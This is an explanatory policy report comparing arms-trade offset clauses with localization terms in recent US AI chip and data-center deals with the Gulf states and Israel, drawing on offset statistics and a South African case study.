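# Localization clauses in compute and chip deals: what the record of arms offsets says about the spread of frontier AI capability

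## What is a localization clause, and what would it mean to spread frontier capability?

A localization clause is a term in a deal that places assets, work, ownership, data or skills in the buyer's country as a condition of the sale. Such terms are most familiar from the arms trade, where they are called offsets. An offset is compensation, such as local work, investment or technology, that a buying government requires from a foreign seller. Virtually all of the United States' partners in defense trade impose some offset requirement, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for Reporting on Offset Agreements*. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, collects data on offsets and also licenses exports of advanced chips. Several governments, most prominently the Gulf states, now want comparable terms when they buy AI chips or let foreign companies build data centers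 in their territory.

Buyers usually hope to gain skills along with the work. If that happened in AI, more countries could build or run very powerful models on their own authority. Arms offsets are a reasonable place to look for evidence because their record spans several decades.

### A purchase with numbers

Suppose a country buys $1 billion of fighter aircraft from an American company and requires offsets worth 60 percent of the price. (These figures are invented.) The company now owes the country $600 million in offset credit and has some years to earn it.

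The air force wants to repair its own engines, so the government offers a multiplier of six on engine-repair technology. A multiplier is the number by which the buyer multiplies the credit for an activity it especially wants. The company supplies manuals, test equipment and a year of instruction worth $50 million, and earns 6 × $50 million = $300 million in credit, half of what it owes. For the other half, it orders $200 million of tail sections from a local factory and buys $100 million of local furniture to resell elsewhere, both credited at face value.

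The engine package and the tail sections are direct offsets, meaning compensation tied to the weapon the country is buying. The furniture is an indirect offset, because it is unrelated to the aircraft. The country has received $350 million of goods, work and instruction against a headline figure of $600 million, and the engine package comes to 5 percent of the price of the aircraft. The factory may also learn something from making the tail sections, but it can make parts to a drawing for years without learning why they are designed that way.

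Most sellers face a penalty if they fall short. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2016), an annual report to Congress, lists penalty terms in 36 of the 38 agreements from 2015. The penalties included damages, extra fees, a larger obligation and bank guarantees. In the invented deal, a company that had earned only $500 million of credit by the deadline might owe 10 percent of the gap, or $10 million. The penalty depends on credit, so unless the contract also sets a test of skill, the company earns its $300 million in credit by delivering the engine package, whether or not a local mechanic can afterwards repair an engine.

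The bureau gives its own hypothetical example, in which a country buys ten jets for $500 million and demands offsets worth the full price. The seller gets a multiplier of six on $30 million of maintenance technology, buys $45 million of marble statues, and supplies $35 million of submarine technology. The statues and the submarine technology are both indirect offsets. "Indirect" means only that the compensation lies outside the sale, so it can cover something as sensitive as submarine technology.

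Real deals carry obligations about as large as the invented one's, but a multiplier of six is rare. Between 1993 and 2015 American firms reported 1,050 contracts with offsets, worth $180.7 billion, with obligations averaging 61 percent of contract value. Only 12 percent of the 14,700 transactions used to meet such obligations had a multiplier above one. Overall, sellers earned $88.8 billion of credit for $75.6 billion of actual value, or about $1.18 of credit per dollar.

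### The kinds of offset

These figures come from reports that US law requires. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Offsets Agreements in Sales of Weapon Systems or Defense-Related Items* (1994), a US firm must report any contract with an offset agreement worth more than $5 million, and any transaction for which it has claimed offset credit of $250,000 or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated both thresholds in its May notice to exporters. The bureau publishes totals but keeps each firm's reports confidential, so readers cannot tell from the data what a given company gave a given country. The data also exclude European, Russian and Chinese sellers.

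The bureau sorts transactions into nine categories. The table gives each category's share of actual value from 1993 to 2015. The last column divides total credit value by total actual value, a rough measure of how much buyers wanted each type of transaction.

| Category | What the seller does | Share of value | Credit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Buys finished goods from local firms | 38.8% | $1.06 |
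| Subcontracting | Has a local firm make a part of the weapon | 19.8% | $1.13 |
| Technology transfer | Shares technology, for example through research abroad or technical help to a joint venture | 17.9% | $1.20 |
| Co-production | Lets local firms make all or part of the weapon under an agreement between the two governments | 5.0% | $1.13 |
| Licensed production | Gives a local producer the technical information to make the weapon or, more often, a part of it | 3.0% | $1.24 |
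| Investment | Puts capital into a local firm or venture | 3.0% | $1.70 |
| Credit assistance | Arranges loans, guarantees or easier payment terms | 2.8% | $1.12 |
| Training | Trains local staff, usually to make or maintain the weapon | 2.5% | $1.65 |
| Other | Anything else | 7.3% | $1.47 |

Buyers offered the most generous credit for investment and training, but the two together made up 5.5 percent of what they received. Purchases of finished goods, which can happen without anyone learning anything, made up the largest share.

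The difference between co-production and licensed production is legal, and the factory work can look identical. Co-production needs a government-to-government sale that authorizes it and a memorandum between the Pentagon and the buying country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* question-and-answer sheet. For judging what a country learns, it makes more sense to define licensed production broadly, as making a foreign design locally with its owner's permission, from assembling kits to full manufacture.

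An offset is a bargain with one seller over one sale, while a local-content requirement is a standing rule that firms must make a set share of a product's value inside the country. The OECD's *Local content requirements* describes these rules as policies that oblige firms to use domestic goods or services in order to operate in an economy. The OECD counted more than 145 new ones in roughly the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

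Trade law groups these arrangements together as offsets. The WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* defines an offset as any condition that encourages local development or improves the balance of payments, and gives domestic content, technology licensing and investment as examples. A promise to build a local data center in return for a government's chip order would easily fit that definition. According to the International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, countries that sign the agreement may not "impose, seek or consider" offsets in the purchases it covers. But a security exception can exempt arms purchases, and Collins, in *Government Procurement with Strings Attached*, finds that only a handful of developed countries have accepted a full ban. The guide's list of signatories as of April 2014 includes neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia.

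### Chips, data centers, weights and licenses

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications at once. Training a model, which means adjusting it on large amounts of data until it performs well, consists mostly of such multiplications, and so does running the finished model. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Training a model near the front of the field takes tens of thousands of these chips or more, working together for weeks or months.

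A data center is the building that holds the chips and the electricity supply, cooling and fast internal network they need. A company in one country can rent chips in another and use them over the internet, so a data center's location is weak evidence of who benefits from it.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the finished product is a file of them. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a matchbox-sized drive. Some companies publish their weights, while others keep them secret and sell only the model's answers. The comparison with arms is weakest here, because a fighter jet can't be copied like a file, and a copied jet would need spare parts. Copied weights work exactly as well as the originals for anyone who has enough chips and the staff to run them.

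An export license is a government's permission to ship a controlled item abroad, often with conditions attached. In the United States, several agencies review each application against the law, foreign policy and national security. Offsets are not exempt, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters that an item they offer as compensation may need its own license. A seller can therefore promise only what its government will let it export. The same limit applies to a chip company that promises a foreign ministry a local data center full of controlled chips.

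### Five levels of capability

Frontier capability is the ability to train models close to the best in existence, or to run them at scale without another's permission. Few countries are near it, and a country can gain a lot from a technology deal without getting any closer. Five levels help distinguish these gains.

1. Using a technology. An air force flies a jet that foreign contractors service. In AI, a ministry sends questions over the internet to a foreign company's model and pays for the answers.

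2. Operating and maintaining it. The air force's own mechanics keep the jet flying. Indian defense planners treat this as a separate purchase: the abbreviations in IDSA's *Transfer of Defence Technology*, a book from a New Delhi defense institute, distinguish the technology a country needs to operate a system from what it needs to maintain, repair or overhaul it. The AI counterpart is a local staff that can run a data center of imported chips, replace the ones that fail and keep thousands of them working as one machine.

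3. Adapting it. The Turkish aircraft maker TAI has upgraded American C-130 transport planes and modified Boeing 737s into early-warning aircraft, as Desouza (2017) recounts in *Transfer of Defence Technology*. In AI, engineers take a model whose weights are public and train it further on, say, their own country's language and laws.

4. Producing it to another's design. India made the Soviet MiG-21 fighter under license. TSMC does this for AI when it manufactures a chip that Nvidia designed. A team that trains a model from scratch by following another laboratory's published method is at this level too.

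5. Designing it. Israel developed its own Gabriel anti-ship missile. In AI, this is the laboratory that devises a new leading model, or the company that designs a new chip.

The scale adapts one from *Arms Production in Developing Countries* (Ross 1981), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force. Ross had no reliable figures for how many weapons developing countries made, so he graded what each country had shown it could do, separately for aircraft, armored vehicles, missiles and ships. Before a country produced anything, it imported weapons and learned to repair them. It then assembled foreign weapons from prefabricated parts, made some of the components, made complete systems under license, modified or copied foreign designs, and finally designed its own. Ross called the sequence an ideal type and found that most countries were at several stages at once.

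Ross placed modification after licensed production, the reverse of the order above. His fourth stage meant substantial redesign or reverse engineering, which is much harder than fitting new equipment to an old airframe. The case for putting adaptation lower is even stronger in AI, because a small team with a few chips can adapt a published model, while a factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars.

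Level four covers a wide range of work. When India began making the Russian Su-30MKI, the first phase consisted of checking, flight-testing and finishing fully imported aircraft, according to FORCE's *The policies and processes for indigenisation of defence equipment need a relook*. The state-owned manufacturer, Hindustan Aeronautics, did the final assembly only in the second phase. Ross graded India's MiG-21 work as production of a complete system, yet *Transfer of Defence Technology to India* (2016) describes it as limited to assembling subsystems and major parts. The phrase "produced under license" can therefore overstate what a country is able to make. India is now negotiating such a deal as the seller, and held advanced talks with Armenia in August on licensed assembly of BrahMos missiles, as Kumar, Khan and Mishra (2026) report in *The road to somewhere*. The AI equivalent of kit assembly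 would be a local plant that bolts imported chips into server racks.

The step from level four to level five requires a different kind of knowledge. Desouza distinguishes know-how, the practical skill of making a thing, from "know-why," the understanding of its design that a country needs to upgrade it substantially or develop a successor. Licensed production in India provided know-how but never know-why.

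A country can design its own weapons and still depend on foreign suppliers. Ross split the top stage in two and put India's Marut fighter in the lower half because the aircraft, though designed in India, used British engines. A country that trains its own model on imported chips is in the same position as India was with the Marut. Ross argued that, in general, a country that starts to make weapons replaces its dependence on foreign arms with dependence on foreign technology.

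Danger does not rise evenly with the levels. A country at level two, with competent operators, enough chips under its own control and a copy of a leading model's weights, already meets the second half of the definition of frontier capability, because it can run the model at scale and nobody can stop it. It could use the model for surveillance or cyberattacks. A country with brilliant designers but few chips does not meet the definition. Neither does a country that hosts a vast data center if a foreign company owns and operates it and keeps the weights locked away from local staff. That country may be no higher than level one.

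To assess a localization clause in an AI deal, we need to know which of the five levels it moves the country to, and whether the country would then hold chips and weights that no outsider can withdraw. We can't determine either from the contract's headline value.

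## What do the recent compute deals ask of buyers and sellers?

Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that until 2025 the United States barred major sales of AI chips to the Gulf states, for fear that the chips would end up in China. A Gulf government that wanted a big data center therefore needed Washington's permission before a contract with a chip company was worth much. Arms exporters seldom have that much bargaining power. A country shopping for fighter jets can often make an American firm compete with a French or Swedish one and collect offsets from the winner. Buyers of the most advanced chips had no comparable alternative, and US officials asked them for a lot in return.

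Most of the public record consists of press releases and fact sheets in which officials and companies paraphrase their agreements. They usually give a data center's size as the electricity it draws. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, Mohammed Soliman estimates that a gigawatt powers roughly 500,000 advanced chips.

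### The United Arab Emirates

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt campus covering ten square miles. At Soliman's rate, that is enough power for 2.5 million chips. G42, the UAE's national AI company (a state-backed firm that buys chips and runs data centers for its country), is to build the campus, but it is less clear who will run it. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a campus "operated in partnership with several US companies," so G42 could have a role in running it. In the same release, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that American companies would operate the data centers and sell American-managed cloud services from them. Who runs the campus matters because local engineers can learn to operate it only if they do some of the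 work.

The computing power is reserved for US hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and approved cloud providers. The release doesn't specify who gives the approval or whether G42 would qualify. Emirati ministries and firms could presumably rent capacity from these providers, but they could also rent it abroad. G42 is building one part of the campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank as partners (G42, 2025).

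In exchange for access to American chips, the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE," according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This is a reciprocal investment term, a commitment by the buying country to invest in the seller's country in return for access. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, the movement of chips to a user or country for which Washington has not approved them. The data center commitment supports a broader Emirati promise, made in March 2025, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

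One item in the same package looks like an ordinary offset. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, is to open an engineering center in Abu Dhabi that will work on AI, data centers and industrial devices.

The governments did not announce how many chips the UAE would get. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* noted that neither the White House nor the State Department had specified the chips, and that the widely repeated figure of up to 500,000 a year came from Reuters and other news outlets. The first official number, in November 2025, was much smaller. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. At Soliman's rate, these would need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of the planned campus's capacity. But the limit covers only G42's purchases,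 and American companies with data centers in the UAE need their own permission.

Commerce made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," and added that its Bureau of Industry and Security was still engaging with the companies about them. G42 calls its own controls on American technology the Regulated Technology Environment. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a system G42 is testing, the "common operating picture," that would help it prove to Washington that only permitted customers use the chips. The system uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster, down to the individual tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. US partners could then check in real time who was using the chips.

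That would be much closer supervision than a periodic inspection. But the embassy is an interested party, the system is a pilot, and Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who praised it, called it voluntary. An earlier assurance agreement, which Microsoft and G42 signed when they announced a $1.5 billion partnership in April 2024, may bind G42 more tightly. It was drawn up in close consultation with both governments and sets standards for cybersecurity, export controls and data protection.

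The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of chips had arrived, without giving a number, and in July the United States raised the country's export-control status. The campus is behind the embassy's schedule, which called for the first 500 megawatts to be running in 2026. In December, G42's data center subsidiary Khazna had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Iran named the site as a target, and the UAE is now replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites around the country, according to Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026), which cites Reuters.

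### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has spread its deals across several suppliers. Its national AI company, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, and has made separate deals with Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

Nvidia (2025) announced the first of these deals in May 2025. Humain would build data centers of up to 500 megawatts over five years, with several hundred thousand chips, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. It would use them partly for "sovereign" models, which a country develops and runs itself. The two companies would also give thousands of Saudi citizens and developers hands-on training in AI, simulation and robotics.

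These requests resemble those made in arms offset negotiations. But the announcement gave no course length, skill standard or deadline for the training, and Nvidia classed the expected benefits as forward-looking statements, the legal label for forecasts that a company doesn't guarantee. Work on a local model has gone further, reaching adaptation, level three on the scale of capability. The Saudi Gazette reported that Humain is using Nvidia's open Nemotron models to train an Arabic chatbot on top of its own language model, ALLaM.

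Humain chose shared ownership in its deal with AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and Cisco, which makes networking equipment. AMD (2025) announced that the three companies would be founding investors in a joint venture with up to 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030. Humain would supply the data centers, and AMD and Cisco would be the exclusive technology partners. AMD also promised a "center of excellence" in Saudi Arabia. The venture was to start operating in 2026 with a 100-megawatt first phase. By August 2026 Humain had AMD chips running for customers, but the venture's next phase, now up to 250 megawatts, was to begin in 2027, according to AMD (2026).

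The xAI agreement is unusual in giving the seller a national market. It provides for the use of xAI's Grok models across Saudi Arabia, along with a data center of more than 500 megawatts, xAI's first big one outside the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Nvidia would supply the chips, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). Musk said the first phase would be 50 megawatts, about a tenth of the total, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025).

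In addition to the company deals, the US and Saudi governments signed a memorandum on AI in November 2025. The State Department's summary, reported in MLex's *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia* (2025), covers the supply of advanced chips, AI infrastructure, "building national capabilities" and investment. The phrase about national capabilities is the closest either government came to a commitment on skills. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) instead emphasizes access to American systems and the protection of US technology from foreign influence. During the Washington visit when the memorandum was signed, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised the kingdom's promised investment in the United States to almost $1 trillion, from the $600 billion given in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic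 $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025).

Humain would also invest in American computing. It has agreed with a US company, Global AI, to develop large data centers in the United States, and its biggest chip plan covers sites in both Saudi Arabia and the United States. This resembles the Emirati term, although no published Saudi text requires Humain to match its projects at home with projects abroad.

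### Qatar and Israel

Qatar's deal is the clearest about how the chips are divided. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qai, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for US-operated data centers in Qatar. All 300,000 would need roughly 600 megawatts at Soliman's rate. Newer chips draw more power, and the total would be about 930 megawatts at the rate Humain expects for its next expansion (84 megawatts for about 27,000 chips).

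The conditions cover physical access to the chips and remote access, meaning use of the chips over a network. Washington issued a separate rule on remote access the same month. The conditions also require the operator to establish who is renting the machines through "know your customer" checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

It is unclear whether US companies own the data centers in the American share or only operate them. Commerce says they operate them, while Morningstar says they own them. Commerce's wording would also fit a Qatari landlord with an American tenant, and that landlord would have more say over what happens to the site when the lease ends.

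A week later, Nvidia announced that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 chips in Israel by 2030, from its Blackwell generation and the next one, Rubin. That figure is Nvidia's expectation of what its customers will install, whereas Qatar's 300,000 is the most a government will permit. Nvidia announced no investment, training or security terms with the Israeli plan. The total in the news headline combines the two figures, and nobody has promised to deliver that many chips.

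### Laws that keep data in the country

Data-residency laws can cause localization without a deal. They require certain data, typically government, health or banking records, to stay on machines inside the country. Like a local-content requirement, this means a cloud company that wants customers with such data has to build there or hire a company that has.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced a $5.3 billion group of data centers for Saudi Arabia in March 2024, more than a year before the Gulf chip deals. The site was due to open in December 2026 and would serve customers who must keep their data in the country, according to the Russian trade publication ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026). Humain and its partners compete for the same customers. In August, AMD advertised their platform as giving customers more control over where their data is stored.

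A country that requires data to be stored within its borders gets a data center, but it has to bargain for anything more than storage. The requirement doesn't determine who owns the data center or whether local engineers work in it. It also doesn't fully keep foreign governments from getting the data, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American courts order American providers to hand over data they control wherever it is stored.

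### Who does what in each deal

The table lists the published roles and terms. "Buyer's terms" bring something to the host country, and "seller's terms" protect or benefit the American side. The split is partly a judgment, since it is rarely clear from the announcements who asked for what.

| Deal | Owns and builds | Operates | Uses | Buyer's terms | Seller's terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE campus | G42 builds; chip ownership unpublished | US companies, perhaps with G42 | US hyperscalers, approved cloud providers, OpenAI | Campus and science park at home; role for G42 | US operators; customer checks; matching data centers in the US; aligned security rules |
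| G42's own chips | G42 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Chips for a national AI company | Security and reporting requirements |
| Humain and Nvidia | Humain | Humain | Saudi ministries and firms; foreign customers | Local models; training for thousands | Security and reporting requirements |
| Humain, AMD and Cisco | Joint venture, in Humain's data centers | Humain, for the systems now running | Humain's customers at home and abroad | Shared ownership; AMD center; control over data location | AMD and Cisco as exclusive technology partners |
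| Humain and xAI | Both develop it; ownership unpublished | Unpublished | xAI, at least in part | Network of sites in the country | Use of Grok nationwide |
| Qatar, up to 100,000 chips | Qai | Unpublished | Unpublished | Chips for a national AI company | Access rules; customer checks; US monitoring |
| Qatar, up to 200,000 chips | Unclear | US companies | Unpublished | Data centers on Qatari soil | US operators; same security rules |
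| Israel | Nvidia's partners | Unpublished | Unpublished | None published | None published |
| AWS in Saudi Arabia | Amazon | Amazon | Customers who need data kept in the country | Data residency | None published |

The three Gulf states have made different bargains over control. The UAE campus keeps American companies at the center, Saudi Arabia has Humain running its own machines, and Qatar has accepted both arrangements in a ratio of one to two. Some of Humain's customers are foreign. Its first customer for a planned campus at Neom, on the Red Sea coast, is the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Of the 84 megawatts in its latest Nvidia expansion, 50 are for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).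 Musk also gave 50 megawatts as the size of xAI's first phase, though the match may be a coincidence.

### Obligations that run from buyer to seller

In the American arms data, sellers took on offset obligations that averaged 61 percent of the contract's value. In the UAE deal, the buyer takes on the only obligation whose size is tied to the amount of computing. For each megawatt at home, the UAE is to put at least one megawatt in the United States, which would be an offset of 100 percent or more.

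How much the commitment burdens the UAE depends on details that the governments have not published. An Emirati fund that finances a data center in Texas gets a share of it or a claim on its income, so the money is an investment and may well be a good one. Because financing counts toward the commitment, the UAE could also meet it by funding projects that American companies were going to build anyway. Arms offsets have a similar weakness when they count purchases of finished goods, but they usually come with a deadline and a penalty, and nothing public indicates that the UAE's commitment has either.

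The national pledges are far bigger and harder to tie to chips. Saudi Arabia's pledge of almost $1 trillion was part of a package that included F-35 fighters, nearly 300 tanks and nuclear cooperation, and no official has put a price on the AI part. Commerce wrote that Qatar's chip deal "follows" a May 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, more than five times Qatar's annual GDP, but it did not make either a condition of the other. These figures show what the buyers were willing to announce to win American goodwill, but they are a poor guide to what anyone owes.

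Duties after delivery also fall mostly on the buyer. An arms maker has no further duties once it has met its offset obligations. The US government checks on weapons it has sold, but a weapon has one owner, while a chip in a data center can serve a different customer every hour. The customer checks and usage tracking are attempts to control who uses the chips, and they continue for as long as the chips are in use.

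American companies promised some things that an offset office would credit, including Nvidia's training, AMD's center and Qualcomm's engineers in Abu Dhabi. None of these promises has a published value. An arms buyer can take delivery of the aircraft for granted and bargain over the extras, but the Gulf buyers seem to have used most of their bargaining power to get chips at all, and to get some of them for their own national companies.

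### Announced, approved and delivered

A chip count in these deals can be a company's goal, the maximum a government has approved, or the number of chips installed. News reports often mix the three.

| Country | Announced or reported | Approved by the US | In place |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus; press reports of up to 500,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 | First batch by May 2026, number unpublished; buildings for 200 MW finished |
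| Saudi Arabia | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in three years, some of them in the US; 1 GW with AMD and Cisco; 500 MW with xAI | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain | Nvidia and AMD systems serving customers, numbers unpublished |
| Qatar | No separate company target | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | No delivery reported |
| Israel | More than 200,000 chips by 2030 | No figure published | No delivery reported under the plan |

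Humain has announced plans for far more chips than the United States has approved for export to it. In November 2025, at an investment forum in Washington, it announced plans to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Its plans around that time also included 150,000 chips for an "AI Zone" in Riyadh with Amazon, according to Fortune (2025). The Commerce Department approved 35,000 in the same week, about a seventeenth of the 600,000. The two figures are not fully comparable, because chips that Humain installs in the United States need no export license, and the split between the United States and Saudi Arabia is not public.

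The first Nvidia shipment reached Humain at the end of 2025, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *HUMAIN receives first shipment of NVIDIA AI GPUs*. By autumn 2026 the company was selling access to Blackwell chips, and the Saudi Ministry of Commerce was using them for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. Middle East AI News reported that Humain expected to reach roughly 35 megawatts by mid-2027, against a target of 1.9 gigawatts for 2030. In October Humain announced the 84-megawatt expansion, with deliveries from late 2026 into 2027, but gave no contract value, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). If the expansion's 27,000 chips are in addition to the original 18,000, Humain will have 45,000 in total and will need permission beyond the November 2025 approval.

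Many of these announcements are based on signed documents, but outsiders have only summaries of the most important ones, including the US–UAE framework, the US–Saudi memorandum and the companies' contracts. US law also keeps most information about individual export licenses confidential. The missing security conditions matter most, because they determine whether G42, Humain or Qai could ever use its chips without American consent. In January 2026, Soliman urged Commerce to publish the requirements for G42 and Humain and noted that the approvals came with no delivery timeline. When Commerce announced the Qatar deal ten months later, it described the security requirements as similar to those in its earlier deals in the region.

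## Across many countries, did arms offsets transfer technology?

Nvidia's promise to train thousands of Saudi citizens and developers is too recent to have results, but arms offsets go back to the 1960s, and several researchers have studied what buyers learned from them. *Arms Trade and Economic Development* (2004), edited by the economists Jurgen Brauer and Paul Dunne, contains more than a dozen case studies of offset deals. Brauer and Dunne (2005) then reviewed the research in *Arms Trade Offsets and Development*. They compared the benefits that governments had promised with the results that researchers had found, and the cost of offset deals with that of buying weapons off the shelf, without compensation.

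They found that offset deals generally cost more, created few lasting jobs and added little to economic development. With "very few exceptions" the deals did not lead to significant technology transfer, "not even within the military sector." One would most expect transfer there, since a direct offset gives a local firm work on the weapon itself.

Brauer and Dunne (2009), in *Arms Trade Offsets*, repeated the finding on technology word for word, so their update adds less than an independent second review would have. They also noted that the United States and the European Union had by then taken official positions against offsets, but that offsets were flourishing anyway.

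A review of case studies is limited by the quality of the cases. Different authors rarely use the same scale for what a factory has learned, so whether a transfer was "significant" is a matter of judgment. They also had little evidence to work with, because very few countries had ever commissioned even one independent audit of an offset contract, as Brauer and Dunne noted (quoted in Confer, 2008, *An Analysis of Second-Tier Arms Producing Countries Offset Policies*).

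### What the American statistics count

The US Commerce Department has the most detailed regular data on offsets. Between 1993 and 2015, American firms agreed to provide $110.9 billion of them. Technology transfer made up 17.9 percent of the actual value they delivered, or about $13.5 billion. Measured by the credit firms received toward their obligations, its share is also about 18 percent, while the share of purchases falls from 39 to 35 percent. The mix varies from year to year, and in 2015 technology transfer came to $554 million, about 11 percent of the total.

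Transparency International U.S.'s *Blissfully Blind* (2024), a report on corruption in offsets, quotes the department's figures for 2021. Fourteen firms reported 558 transactions in 21 countries, and about two-thirds of the value was indirect. Investment was the largest category, at $2.1 billion, although it had made up only 3 percent of the total from 1993 to 2015. It can be working capital for a local company, but it can also be money an American firm spends expanding its own foreign subsidiary.

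The department may be missing a lot of offsets. It reported that firms signed only $1.41 billion of new offset agreements in 2021, and attributed the low figure partly to the pandemic. Transparency International U.S. estimated that one American arms-sales program alone had created $26.1 billion to $34.5 billion of obligations in fiscal year 2021, and suspects that companies underreport. It multiplied the value of proposed sales by each buyer's required offset percentage. Proposed sales can take years to become contracts, and some never do, so the two figures measure different things. Still, a gap of roughly twentyfold is hard to explain by timing alone.

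Even complete figures would not show whether recipients had learned to do anything new, because the reported values, like the credit in the invented fighter deal, do not depend on it. If AI companies reported their deals the same way, Nvidia's Saudi program would appear as a sum under "training," with no indication of whether any trainee could run a cluster of chips.

The price of a technology is also a poor guide to how much knowledge it contains. Flamm (1999), in *The Policy Context for Military Aerospace Offsets*, gives the example of a company that licenses technology to Japan for $800 million after American taxpayers spent $4 billion developing it. He uses the example to explain why a company may sell technology for less than it is worth to the country, but it also shows how far a recorded value can be from the cost of creating the knowledge. A recorded value can also overstate the knowledge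 transferred, as when a seller puts a high price on manuals that the buyer's engineers can't use.

The categories are also imprecise. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security has acknowledged that a "study" could count as technology transfer, while a subcontract to make wing panels is counted as subcontracting even if the factory learns a new way to cut titanium. Many buyers also let companies bank surplus credit for later sales, and companies have traded credits with one another, according to *Defense Trade* (Schinasi, 2004), testimony to Congress from an official of its audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO).

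Congress asked for the data to find out whether offsets hurt American industry, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's own analysis is mostly about jobs. The bureau estimated that export contracts with offsets supported about 146,500 job opportunities in American manufacturing in 2013–2015, and that the offset work placed abroad would have supported about 46,500 if Americans had done it. No agency surveys the foreign recipients. In the bureau's 2024 filing, *Offsets in Military Exports*, officials expected only about 30 firms to report, spending an average of twelve hours each on their yearly reports. They had looked for another organization with equally detailed data and found none.

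### Inside South Africa's scoring system

South Africa is the best-documented case of how a buyer awards offset credit. In December 1999 it completed the purchase of jets from BAE and Saab, helicopters from Agusta, and submarines and corvettes from two German consortiums. The French company Thales supplied the corvettes' combat systems. The purchase cost an estimated $6 billion to $7 billion between 2000 and 2020. The American statistics don't include it because all the main contractors were European.

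The details came out through a commission of inquiry that President Jacob Zuma appointed in 2011. Five years later, the commission concluded that the companies had substantially met their offset obligations. In 2019 the High Court ordered that the report be disregarded because the commission had made no attempt to investigate. By then, officials from the Department of Trade and Industry had testified in public, and the commission's staff had gathered records of the money behind the credits. *Offsets in practice* (Holden, 2020) analyzes these records. Holden, who investigates the arms trade and had already written or co-written two books on the purchase, had access to some of the documents because the commission had subpoenaed him as a witness. He is not neutral, but the figures come mainly from the department's own files.

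The government had used offsets to help justify the purchase to the public and choose the winners. It announced that the deal would generate more than $10 billion of economic activity and 65,000 jobs. Technical suitability, financing and offsets each made up a third of a bidder's score, and several winners depended on offsets to make up for a weaker product or a higher price.

The original contracts gave one dollar of credit for each dollar invested. Paul Jourdan, a senior official, recalled the negotiators' view that under any other system "the targets would require little effort to be achieved." Soon after the signing, the trade minister, Alec Erwin, allowed other ways of awarding credit. The department could apply large multipliers to projects it considered strategic. It also offered "package deals," in which a company received its credits in advance and kept them whatever happened to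 the project. A company that funded part of a project could claim credit for the full investment by arguing that the project would not have gone ahead without its money.

The table compares what each contractor invested with the investment credit it received.

| Contractor | Actual investment | Investment credit | Credit per dollar or euro invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE and Saab | $225m | $2,012m | 8.9 |
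| Thales | $140m | $199m | 1.4 |
| Agusta | $71m | $185m | 2.6 |
| German Frigate Consortium | €44m | €517m | 11.6 |
| German Submarine Consortium | €60m | €961m | 16.1 |

Together the companies invested about a seventh of what they had originally promised. Holden also calculates much larger ratios, about 19 for the dollar contracts and 50 for the euro ones, by adding the credits for local and export sales. Those ratios are less reliable because they compare credits for both sales and investment with investment alone. Some of the sales probably did take place, but nobody knows their true value.

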